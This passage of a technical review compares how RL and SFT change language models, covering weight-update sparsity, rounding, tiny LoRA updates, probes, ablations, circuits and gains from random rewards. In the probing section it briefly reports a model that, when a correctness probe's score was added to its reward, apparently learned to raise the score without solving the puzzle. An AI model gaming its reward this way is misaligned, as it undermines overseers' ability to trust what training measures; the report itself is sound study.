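Across the full set, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 36% to 92%. The gap is still large, but the percentages depend on the test used. For DeepScaleR, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the older fixed tolerance and found 77.4% of the weights unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. *Sparsity Curse* also reports an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 46.5%, so the ranges for the two methods overlap.

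### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate limits the size of each update. On-policy RL reweights answers that the model already gives, so one step can change its output probabilities only a little. If the KL divergence of a step is at most $K$, then for small steps the weight change $\Delta$ satisfies approximately

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

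Here $\mu$ is the minimum sensitivity of the outputs to a weight change, taken over all directions the update can take. Where the outputs are very sensitive, even a small $\Delta$ would reach the KL limit.

The second gate concerns where the change goes. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and a few strong patterns do much of the work. Let $\gamma_k$ be the gap in strength between the $k$-th pattern and the next. A standard theorem limits how far a change $\Delta W$ can rotate the space of the $k$ strongest patterns:

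$$\sin\Theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k}$$

If the gap is 0.5 and the change has size 0.01, the rotation is at most about one degree. Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model therefore steers RL away from the strong patterns and towards directions where changes affect the outputs less. The third gate is numerical precision. Rounding the weights to bfloat16 erases very small changes, which makes the update look sparse.

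The mathematics supports the first part of this account better than the second. Both bounds hold for any sufficiently small change, including one made by SFT, and they cover only a single training step. Small rotations could add up over thousands of steps, so the researchers also had to measure finished models.

In an analysis of Huan and colleagues' 14B models, RL barely rotated the strongest patterns in the weights and left the singular values almost the same, while SFT changed both much more. However, SFT used a much higher learning rate, which by itself would be expected to rotate the patterns further.

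Next, they identified "principal weights", the largest entries in an approximation of each weight matrix built from only its strongest patterns. RL changed fewer of these weights, and more of the weights close to zero, than chance would predict. The model learned worst when they ran RL on only the principal half of the weights. When they trained only the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, about 70% of the total, training closely followed ordinary RL.

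In the most direct test of the geometry claim, researchers rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the layers computed. In an attention head, the value matrix writes information into internal coordinates and the output matrix reads it out, so rotating both matrices by the same amount leaves the head's output unchanged. The researchers also shuffled the order of the heads in one of the layers.

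After RL, the positions of the changed weights in the two rotated layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at the level of chance, while the overlap stayed high in all the other layers. So the positions depend on how the pretrained matrices are written, and aren't fixed by the training data or the software. But the rotation also changes the size of each individual weight, and large weights are harder to change in bfloat16, so the test can't separate the effect of sensitivity from that of size.

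### Rounding and the learning rate

The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 to 0.031), the gap is 0.00012. A weight stored as 0.02 therefore keeps its stored value until training moves it by more than half a gap, or 0.000061.

Most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's average recent gradient by its typical size, so nearly every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, whatever its gradient's size. At a typical RL rate of 0.000001, it takes about 61 updates in the same direction to change the weight's stored value. At the SFT rate of 0.00005 in Huan and colleagues' experiment, it takes two.

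Training programs usually keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where the small updates add up, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, measured the effect of this rounding on a 1.5B model whose median weight was 0.025. After four RL updates, 98.84% of the bfloat16 weights still had their original values.

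Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that most weights receive no gradient at all. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found the opposite when they trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same from one step to the next. They also proved that an Adam update can't exceed

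$$|\Delta w| \le \eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the two $\beta$ values set how quickly Adam forgets old gradients. With common settings the limit is 1.4 or 10 times the learning rate. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models were too large for a typical update to change their stored value in one step.

They conclude that sparsity depends mainly on the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the rate. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld and colleagues found that it disappeared with pure 32-bit training.

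Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small updates would eventually add up in the 32-bit copy and cross the threshold. How soon they cross it depends on how consistently the updates agree in direction. If their signs were random, the typical distance after $N$ updates would be only $\sqrt{N}$ times the learning rate, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 3,700 updates to move half a gap, which is more than many RL runs make. This rough estimate would also explain why ProRL, which trained for more than 3,000 steps, left so few weights unchanged. But R1-Zero trained for even longer and left 86% unchanged by the looser test, so training length isn't the only factor.

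Weight size could also explain some of the other findings. Two RL runs from the same model start with the same small weights, and these are the easiest to change, so the changed positions should overlap even if the runs learn different things. In one layer of the distilled 1.5B model, five RL runs had an average overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Principal weights tend to be large, which may be why RL seems to avoid them and why training them alone works badly.

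In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether on-policy text makes updates sparse when the learning rate is the same. They used distillation, training a 1B Llama student to match the token probabilities of an 8B teacher. They varied whether the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) wrote the text, and ran every version at two learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the weights moved by less than 0.000001. At 0.00005, 52% to 60% did. In every matched comparison, the teacher's text gave updates at least as sparse as the student's.

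*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation left 83% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on fixed data left 27% unchanged. But the SFT run also moved the weights about 17 times as far, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training on the model's own text. Miahi and Belilovsky made their RL less on-policy by reusing rollouts for up to 32 steps, and more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed unchanged at each step.

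Higher learning rates made RL fail in both Rajani and colleagues' experiment and Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. In the latter, training became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005. RL does make small updates as people use it in practice, but SFT with equally small updates would also look sparse.

The sparsity does not seem to help RL either. Nazemi and colleagues replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. Small updates then take effect on average instead of disappearing. With this change, RL reached the same reward in fewer steps on models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters, although the runs with ordinary rounding usually caught up on AIME later in training.

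The optimizer also seems to explain the updates' high rank. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compared Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. SGD did about as well in RLVR but changed only 0.01% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, compared with about 10% for Adam. Its updates also had much lower rank, so RL can work without the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

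### How much a change in the weights alters the outputs

Counting changed weights treats them all as equally important. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, instead measured how much an update changes the model's next-token probabilities, compared with a random change of the same size. He calls the ratio leverage:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^\top F \Delta}{\mathbb{E}_R\,[R^\top F R]}, \qquad \|R\| = \|\Delta\|$$

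In this formula, $\Delta$ is the update, $R$ is a random change and $F$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. For a small update, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$ is the KL divergence it causes. Shiromani measured this divergence on a mixture of web, chat, maths and code text. The table covers released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gives the distance the weights moved as a share of their overall size.

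| Training stage | Distance moved | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL directly on the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

An RL update has more leverage than an SFT update, meaning that it changes the outputs far more for its size. But SFT moved the weights at least 100 times as far, and leverage falls as SFT continues. Shiromani trained a 7B model with SFT, took measurements during training, and found that the released RL updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of SFT updates of the same size. Most of the hundredfold gap in leverage therefore comes from how far each stage moved the weights.

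Leverage measures how much the outputs change, not whether they improve. The highest values belong to DPO models, which developers mostly train on people's preferences rather than on maths answers. Shiromani also showed that SFT can produce sparse updates. When he trained a 0.5B model with either SFT or DPO, without the 32-bit copy, 99% of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 0.0000005, about 90% at 0.000005, and 36% to 46% at 0.00005.

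Model merging provides another test of what these updates contain. To merge two models with the same starting point, one can average their changes and add the result to the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues found that RL models interfered with each other more than SFT models did when merged, even though RL changes fewer weights. They merged a pair of 7B RL models and, separately, a pair of 7B SFT models, using several standard methods, and tested the results on GSM8K. With every method, the merged RL model scored below the average of its two parents, while the merged SFT model scored above its parents' average. However, the SFT parents had lower scores, which left more room for improvement, and the test covered only one pair of each kind.

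Both RL models were good at maths, yet their weight changes were almost orthogonal in every layer, meaning that the direction of one model's changes gave practically no information about the direction of the other's. This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. found, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

Quite different weight changes can thus lead to similar skill, which limits what weight statistics can explain. Neither a map of changed weights nor a stable spectrum identifies the calculation that led to a right answer. The spectrum would look the same whether RL had taught the model to check its work or only to put its answer in a box. Identifying the calculation would require running the model on a problem and observing how the changed weights affect its internal activity.

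Large weight changes during SFT can make later RL less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model on maths for either 2 or 32 epochs. The longer run moved some weights very far, raised the MATH-500 score only from 15.2% to 15.8%, and cut the average entropy of the next-token probabilities from 0.184 to 0.024. RL then produced larger gradients but smaller weight changes and smaller gains than it did after the short run. RL worked better when the team first moved the over-trained weights partway back to the base model's values and reset the neurons most responsible for the model's overconfidence.

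### Training only a few numbers

Instead of measuring a finished update, researchers can limit the size of the update in advance and see how much the model still learns. The usual tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + AB$$

The number of columns in $A$ sets the rank. At rank 1, each matrix can change in only one direction. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which rank-1 LoRA matched full training in RL. The nearly full-rank updates of ordinary RL therefore contain much more than the task requires. *Structure Over Scale* found that under GRPO with moderate batch sizes, raising the rank past a threshold could make performance collapse permanently.

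Even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8B Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest patterns already in $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and several weight matrices can share them. An update with 13 of these numbers takes up 26 bytes.

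The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with both methods, choosing the best learning rate for each number of trained parameters. The model scored 76% before training. With 13 trained parameters, RL raised the score to 91% and SFT to 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and over many rollouts the effects of irrelevant wording cancel out. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of a reference solution without indicating which ones matter, so much of a small update's capacity is used to learn the wording.

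The experiment doesn't prove that the reward makes the difference, because the SFT models learned from solutions they hadn't written. The experiment did not test SFT on the model's own correct answers, which would contain much less unfamiliar wording. Larger SFT datasets seem to need more capacity. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning traces, and LoRA did not surpass full fine-tuning even at rank 256. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, LoRA falls behind when a dataset exceeds its capacity.

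The GSM8K result is strong evidence for elicitation, since 26 bytes leave almost no room to store new mathematics. Some of the gain may not be mathematical, though. In the team's second experiment, which used a different prompt and harder training problems, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. The table shows that experiment's average scores over six maths tests, all with RL.

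| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| About 100,000 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the Instruct model, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. But this model had already gone through post-training, so it had less room to improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got only 29% of the full gain from 196 parameters and 70% from 392. On AIME24, it scored 30.0% with about 100,000 trained parameters and 40.0% with full training, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. On GSM8K, Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

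Even an update this small affects several parts of the network. The 7B model has 28 layers with seven trainable matrices each, 196 in total, so about 15 matrices share each of the 13 numbers. Changing one number alters attention and MLP weights in several places at once, and it is impossible to tell from its value which of those changes improved the answers.

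## Hidden states, layers and attention heads

Changes to a model's weights affect its answers only by changing its internal activity as it works on a problem. Researchers have recorded this activity in RL and SFT models, switched parts of it off, and estimated which components influence the output. Most of the evidence suggests that RL changes the solution a model writes more than it changes what the model represents about the problem. However, many of the studies compare an SFT model with the same model after further RL, so they test what RL adds to SFT rather than which method works better alone.

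### Predicting whether an answer is right

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researcher runs the model on many problems, records the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and labels each recording, for instance with whether the model's final answer was right. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only a vector $w$ and a number $b$ to fit the labels with

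$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

If the probe also does well on new problems, a single direction in activation space separates right answers from wrong ones. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

In *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind at each layer of RL and SFT models. The probes tended to predict correctness more accurately in the RL models, which the team interprets as a sign of better-structured hidden states. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) saw a similar change within one model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the Countdown number puzzle and probed it at the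 end of each solution. The AUROC rose from 0.912 after SFT to 0.982 after 100 further steps of RL.

Comparing probe accuracy between two models can be misleading when one is better at the task. On MATH500, a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted that the model's answer was right would be 77% accurate for Shi and colleagues' 4B RL model and 68% accurate for their SFT model. Accuracy comparisons need to correct for this difference, but AUROC comparisons don't.

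Even a very good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe's score to the RL reward, performance collapsed, presumably because the model found ways to raise the score without solving the puzzle.

### How task format can fool a probe

A probe may also separate groups of texts by something other than the property the researcher wants to detect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, showed this with Qwen3-14B and 750 questions meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different test set with its own question style, and one set offered two options per question instead of four.

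The team then removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the test set, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. But each type of reasoning came from exactly one test set, so removing all trace of the test set also removes all trace of the reasoning type, whatever the model represents. Because the design can't separate the reasoning type from the test set, the drop isn't evidence that the model reasons in the same way on all three test sets.

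In a more direct test, the team took the difference between the average hidden states for two types of reasoning and added it to the residual stream as the model worked. By their measure, accuracy recovered to 40.0%, compared with 31.7% for random directions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.286). The direction separated the two types perfectly, but adding it had no clear effect on the model's behaviour beyond that of random directions.

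Correctness probes have the same weakness. Some answers are wrong because the model reached the length limit, repeated itself or never stated a result, and training changes how often these failures happen. A probe could score well by detecting them, without using any information about the mathematics. To rule this out, researchers would need to match right and wrong answers for length and format in both the RL and the SFT model.

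### Before and after the model writes

Probes can also test whether the hidden state contains the answer to a problem. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned maths problems and logic puzzles into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, then probed the last layer at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with six models from the same family, including two distilled models and one of the SimpleRL models. Because they also trained a few special token embeddings as part of the probe, they ran it on a network with random weights as a control.

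The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent and the largest gain over the base model by any of the six models, in percentage points.

| Task | Random network, probe | Base model, probe | Largest gain, probe | Largest gain, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, true or false | 53.7 | 64.9 | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 51.5 | 61.0 | 12.1 | 54.3 |
| Hard logic puzzles, true or false | 52.2 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
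| Hard logic puzzles, multiple choice | 25.0 | 37.0 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

The base model's hidden state already contained some information about the answer, and later training added little to it compared with how much it improved the written answers. Even the gains of 10 to 12 points on MATH may not come from RL or SFT, because one of the six models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had more pretraining on mathematics, and DeepSeek's distilled model started from it.

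The distilled models had better probe scores than the RL model and gave more correct answers. This does not necessarily contradict Rahman and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because one probe reads out the answer to the problem and the other predicts whether the model's own attempt will succeed. The distilled models had also learned from a much stronger teacher.

Zhang, Li and colleagues then repeated the probe at later points in each solution. On MATH and the logic puzzles, probe accuracy changed as the model wrote, and the strongest reasoning models ended with the highest accuracy. It barely changed on questions about made-up facts, which need little reasoning. On an easy deduction task where the base model's probe accuracy started near 100%, accuracy fell during the solution, most of all in the strong reasoning models, so long reasoning can apparently make an initially clear answer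 less clear.

To find the cause of the shifts, the team gave the instruction-tuned model solutions written by the base model, by itself and by the distilled model. Its probe accuracy then tracked that of the model that wrote the solution. Inserting a row of dots of the same length, a repeat of the problem or a solution to an unrelated problem didn't help. Only the text changed between these runs, so this is causal evidence that the content of the solution matters more than extra computation or the weights of the model reading it. However, a good solution usually reaches the answer, which a probe can then read from the text.

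In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) ran a related swap on addition problems with two to six digits, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each of three successive training stages: SFT, preference training with DPO, and RLVR. When each model had to answer from another's written reasoning, the RLVR model's text led to higher accuracy whichever model read it. Given the same text, all three models did about equally well. RLVR had improved the reasoning the model wrote but had not noticeably improved its ability to use the reasoning it read.

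Dalton's probes, by contrast, detected carries (the 1 carried to the next column in 7 + 8 = 15) about equally well after SFT and after RLVR. He also tested whether the models use this information. In 245 + 132 = 377, nothing carries into the tens column. If an intervention made the model act as though a 1 were carried there, the answer should become 387.

Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream did not control the carry in this way. Dalton also replaced activations just before the relevant column with activations from a problem with the opposite carry, and got the predicted answer in none of 64 cases. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded in 1 of 64 cases for the SFT model and 8 of 64 for the RLVR model. The models may compute carries in a more distributed way than a single direction can capture, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

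### Arithmetic mistakes through an RL run

Most of these comparisons use only finished models. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, instead studied 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from an RL run, from step 200 to step 2,600. They tested whether the model's hidden states carried information about a mistake in an earlier step. They took school word problems that the model had solved, inserted a mistake into an early step of each solution, for instance by adding 3 to one of the numbers, and let the model continue. They then used a probe to distinguish these solutions from the originals, based on the hidden state at a later step that depended on the altered one.

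The AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, a spread within the margin of error. Results for two other kinds of mistake were equally flat. The method could detect change where there was some, since a probe trained to tell early from late versions of the model reached 0.93 at the final answer. The same probe was close to chance at the reasoning steps.

This result is compatible with the improvement that Yeung and Ramaswamy found. Their probe read the end of a solution, where Bangera and Gupta also found a change. RL could make the model's state at the answer more informative without changing how the model represents a mistake halfway through.

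The flat result has a narrow scope, however. The study had no SFT run for comparison, and the first saved version of the model had already been through 200 steps of RL, so any quick early change would have been missed. RL also raised pass@1 only from 58.0% to 61.3%, which left little improvement to explain. Bangera and Gupta point out that pass@256 rose too, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 128.

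### How far the hidden states move

Probes look for one property at a time. Another approach is to compare the overall arrangement of two models' hidden states. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, ran pairs of models on the same text and checked whether each token's hidden state had the same nearest neighbours in both. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the sets of $k$ nearest neighbours of token $i$ in the two models, the overlap is

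$$\frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i) \cup N_Y(i)|}$$

averaged over all tokens. With $k=5$, the overlap was 0.052 between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the version distilled from R1, and 0.455 between that distilled model and ProRL, which others had trained further with RL. In the RL pair, a token kept about three of its five neighbours on average. In the SFT pair, it kept about one in ten.

The comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods because SFT had to turn a base model into one that writes long reasoning traces, while RL started from a model that already wrote them. But when Huan and colleagues started both methods from the same base model, they also found that RL moved the hidden states less than SFT did.

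Chan and colleagues also tested whether each coordinate in one model's hidden state corresponds to a single coordinate in the other's. Their measure runs from 0, when every coordinate is a mixture of all the others, to 1, when the match is one-to-one. The SFT pair scored 0.11, and two small SimpleRL models scored 0.95 and 0.99 against their base models. ProRL scored only 0.16, which is close enough to the SFT pair's score to suggest heavy mixing, although the paper describes ProRL's mapping as nearly one-to-one. A long RL run can evidently rearrange a model's coordinates almost as thoroughly as SFT does, even if it keeps more of the neighbours.

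The team originally wanted to find out whether RL makes a model a better starting point for an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector for uses such as search. It didn't. In all four pairs, after identical further training, the model that started from the RL version scored within 0.7 points of the one that started from its predecessor on all three benchmarks. In the one SFT pair, the score fell by 12 points on a multilingual benchmark and rose by a point or less on the other two. RL's improvements therefore did not extend to the general-purpose representation of meaning that these benchmarks test.

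### Removing layers

Researchers get causal evidence about a component by disabling it. In mean ablation, they replace the component's output with its average over many inputs. The average carries no information about the current problem, but it stays close to what later layers normally receive. If accuracy drops, it depended on the problem-specific information in the component's output.

Rahman and colleagues applied mean ablation to the layers of RL and SFT models. Later layers were progressively more important in the RL models, while all layers mattered about equally in the SFT models. The team concludes that RL fundamentally restructures how a model processes problems, which does not fit easily with the small changes found in most of the probing studies.

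The contrast is causal in that removing a late layer hurts an RL model more than removing an early one, but this doesn't show what the late layers contribute. They might do more of the mathematics, or they might choose the next word and present the answer, which would fit the change Bangera and Gupta found at the final answer.

Ablation does not show that RL caused the difference between the models, either. Rahman and colleagues also measured how much the length of a model's answers varied across repeated attempts at a problem. Some RL models varied more than their SFT counterparts and others were very consistent, so the team suggests that the whole training pipeline may matter more than the choice between RL and SFT. The same could be true of the layer pattern, since pipelines can differ in data and training length as well as in method.

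### Estimating the importance of each connection

Ablation needs a separate run for every component, which is slow when a model has many thousands of connections between them. Edge attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the effect of removing each one. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input $H$ of a later component is a sum that includes the output $O$ of each earlier one. Cutting the connection between them means subtracting $O$ from $H$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a text, the loss then changes by approximately

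$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_H \mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss responds to small changes in $H$. Suppose the gradient is (0.1, −0.2) and $O$ is (1, 2). Their inner product is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so cutting the connection should raise the loss by about 0.3. This means the connection was helping. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection. The formula is a linear approximation of the loss, so it can be wrong when $O$ is large.

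Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used this method on four models of about 7 billion parameters, each before and after a further stage of training. That stage was RL on the model's own samples for three of the models and DPO for the fourth. They chose maths problems that both versions of a model solved with answers of similar length, and computed each version's loss on the first part of its own answer.

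The average size of the scores mostly rose after RL. On the longest stretch of MATH answers tested, it rose by 7% for DeepSeek-Math and 13% for a Mistral model. The scores also became more varied, with fewer extreme values. DPO brought no consistent increase. Even after RL, DeepSeek-Math's average score on a set of college maths problems fell at three of the four lengths tested.

The researchers conclude that RL strengthens the signals inside the model and spreads them over more pathways because RL trains on many different solutions. But the score multiplies a component's output by the gradient of the loss, so the score can also rise when the output stays the same and the loss becomes more sensitive to it. The team also scored each model on text it had generated itself, which RL had changed. In the main comparison, they did not cut any connections to check the estimates, so the finding is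 correlational.

### Heads that stay and heads that come and go

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, come closer to a direct comparison of the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SFT and with GRPO on the same dataset, and saved each model every 100 steps. They used a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between a normal and a corrupted input. They call the strongest connections the model's circuit for a task, in this case AIME problems.

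The original model's circuit contained 56 attention heads. SFT added 34 and GRPO added 19. Park and his co-authors call these added heads emergent, although every head was in the network from the start and only its importance had changed. About half of the SFT heads had appeared by step 100, and nearly all that appeared stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit throughout training, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The researchers describe SFT as adding a fixed set of heads and GRPO as searching for a good configuration by trying heads and discarding those that don't help.

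Heads may enter and leave the circuit without any search taking place. A head counts as part of the circuit only if its connections rank above a cut-off, and small updates could push it back and forth across that line. Some heads may also count as new only because the text used to build the circuits differed. The team gave reasoning models openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and the original models more formal ones.

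To check that the heads matter, the researchers set the outputs of about 5 to 10 heads to zero. The table shows the results for DeepSeek's distilled models, in percent.

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New since distillation | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 |
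| 1.5B | In the circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New since distillation | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Only in the original model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B | In the circuit for trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, switching off the new heads lowered every score, but switching off heads from the trivia circuit left the model unable to do maths. In the larger model, switching off the new heads raised both AIME scores. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the changes amount to between one and four problems. These results don't show that the new heads make the distilled models better at maths.

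The tests on the team's own runs are no clearer. Switching off about 10 of the new SFT heads brought scores close to zero, but the trivia result shows how easily a 1.5B model breaks. For GRPO, the researchers changed the strength of some newly important heads in the original model. Amplifying them by 30% raised its MATH score from 56 to 60, and halving them instead raised it to 63. Halving them also cut the AIME24 score from 13.3 to 3.3. The heads therefore affect the answers, but these results don't show that GRPO had found useful ones.

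### Which circuits each method damages

The same tools can show how learning a new skill affects a model's circuits for older ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares RL and SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a science task instead of maths. Both methods left the original circuits largely intact while the models had learned only a little of the new task. Past a certain point in learning it, SFT began to reorganise them heavily, while RL remained comparatively stable and kept more of the earlier skills. However, SFT learned the new task faster, and RL sometimes did not learn it fully.

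After training, the SFT circuit had about 265 heads and the RL circuit about 295. The researchers conclude that SFT compresses the new behaviour into a smaller circuit. *Thinking Sparks!* found the opposite pattern, with SFT adding more heads than GRPO. It's hard to say which pattern is typical because the two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of a circuit.

The findings on forgetting conflict more clearly. Huan and colleagues' results fit the theory that RL models forget less because their outputs stay closer to the original model's. In the science experiment, however, the RL model had a larger KL divergence than the SFT model and still forgot less. If this result holds up, closeness in outputs can't be the whole explanation. A model may be able to change its outputs considerably while keeping most of the circuits behind its earlier skills.

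### Gains from random and false rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that RL can improve a model's mathematics even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. This is hard to explain if RL works by reinforcing good reasoning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in RLVR, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The same model family also improved with rewards for format alone and for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

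Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything on average, because each solution is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. GRPO's clipping can upset this balance. With the usual limits, a token with a probability of 90% is clipped if it falls to 72%, but its probability can't rise far enough to be clipped. Clipping therefore limits some decreases in the probability of likely tokens but no increases, so the model increasingly favours what it already tends to write. Shao and colleagues argue that this amplified Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on maths problems. Others object that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains.

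A competing explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan and colleagues propose that training with false rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning, and they look for the components responsible. Bangera and Gupta cite this work as evidence that researchers can locate such internal changes causally. If this explanation is right, some of the circuits that become more active during RL on Qwen models may serve recall rather than reasoning.

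Memorised answers are unlikely to explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on training questions from outside Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, although it acknowledges that the MATH500 test itself may be contaminated. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards and replaced the text of every question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. After 500 steps, accuracy on held-out questions had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

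Those inputs contained no mathematics to learn, and the rewards contained no information about correctness. The model must already have been able to solve many of the held-out questions, and training only made it respond to the instruction more usefully. The experiment is strong evidence that elicitation alone can produce large gains, at least in a model that initially performs far below its ability. It also gives circuit researchers a useful control, because any change that appears with both random and correct rewards can't depend on learning which answers are right.

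## Comparing features with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

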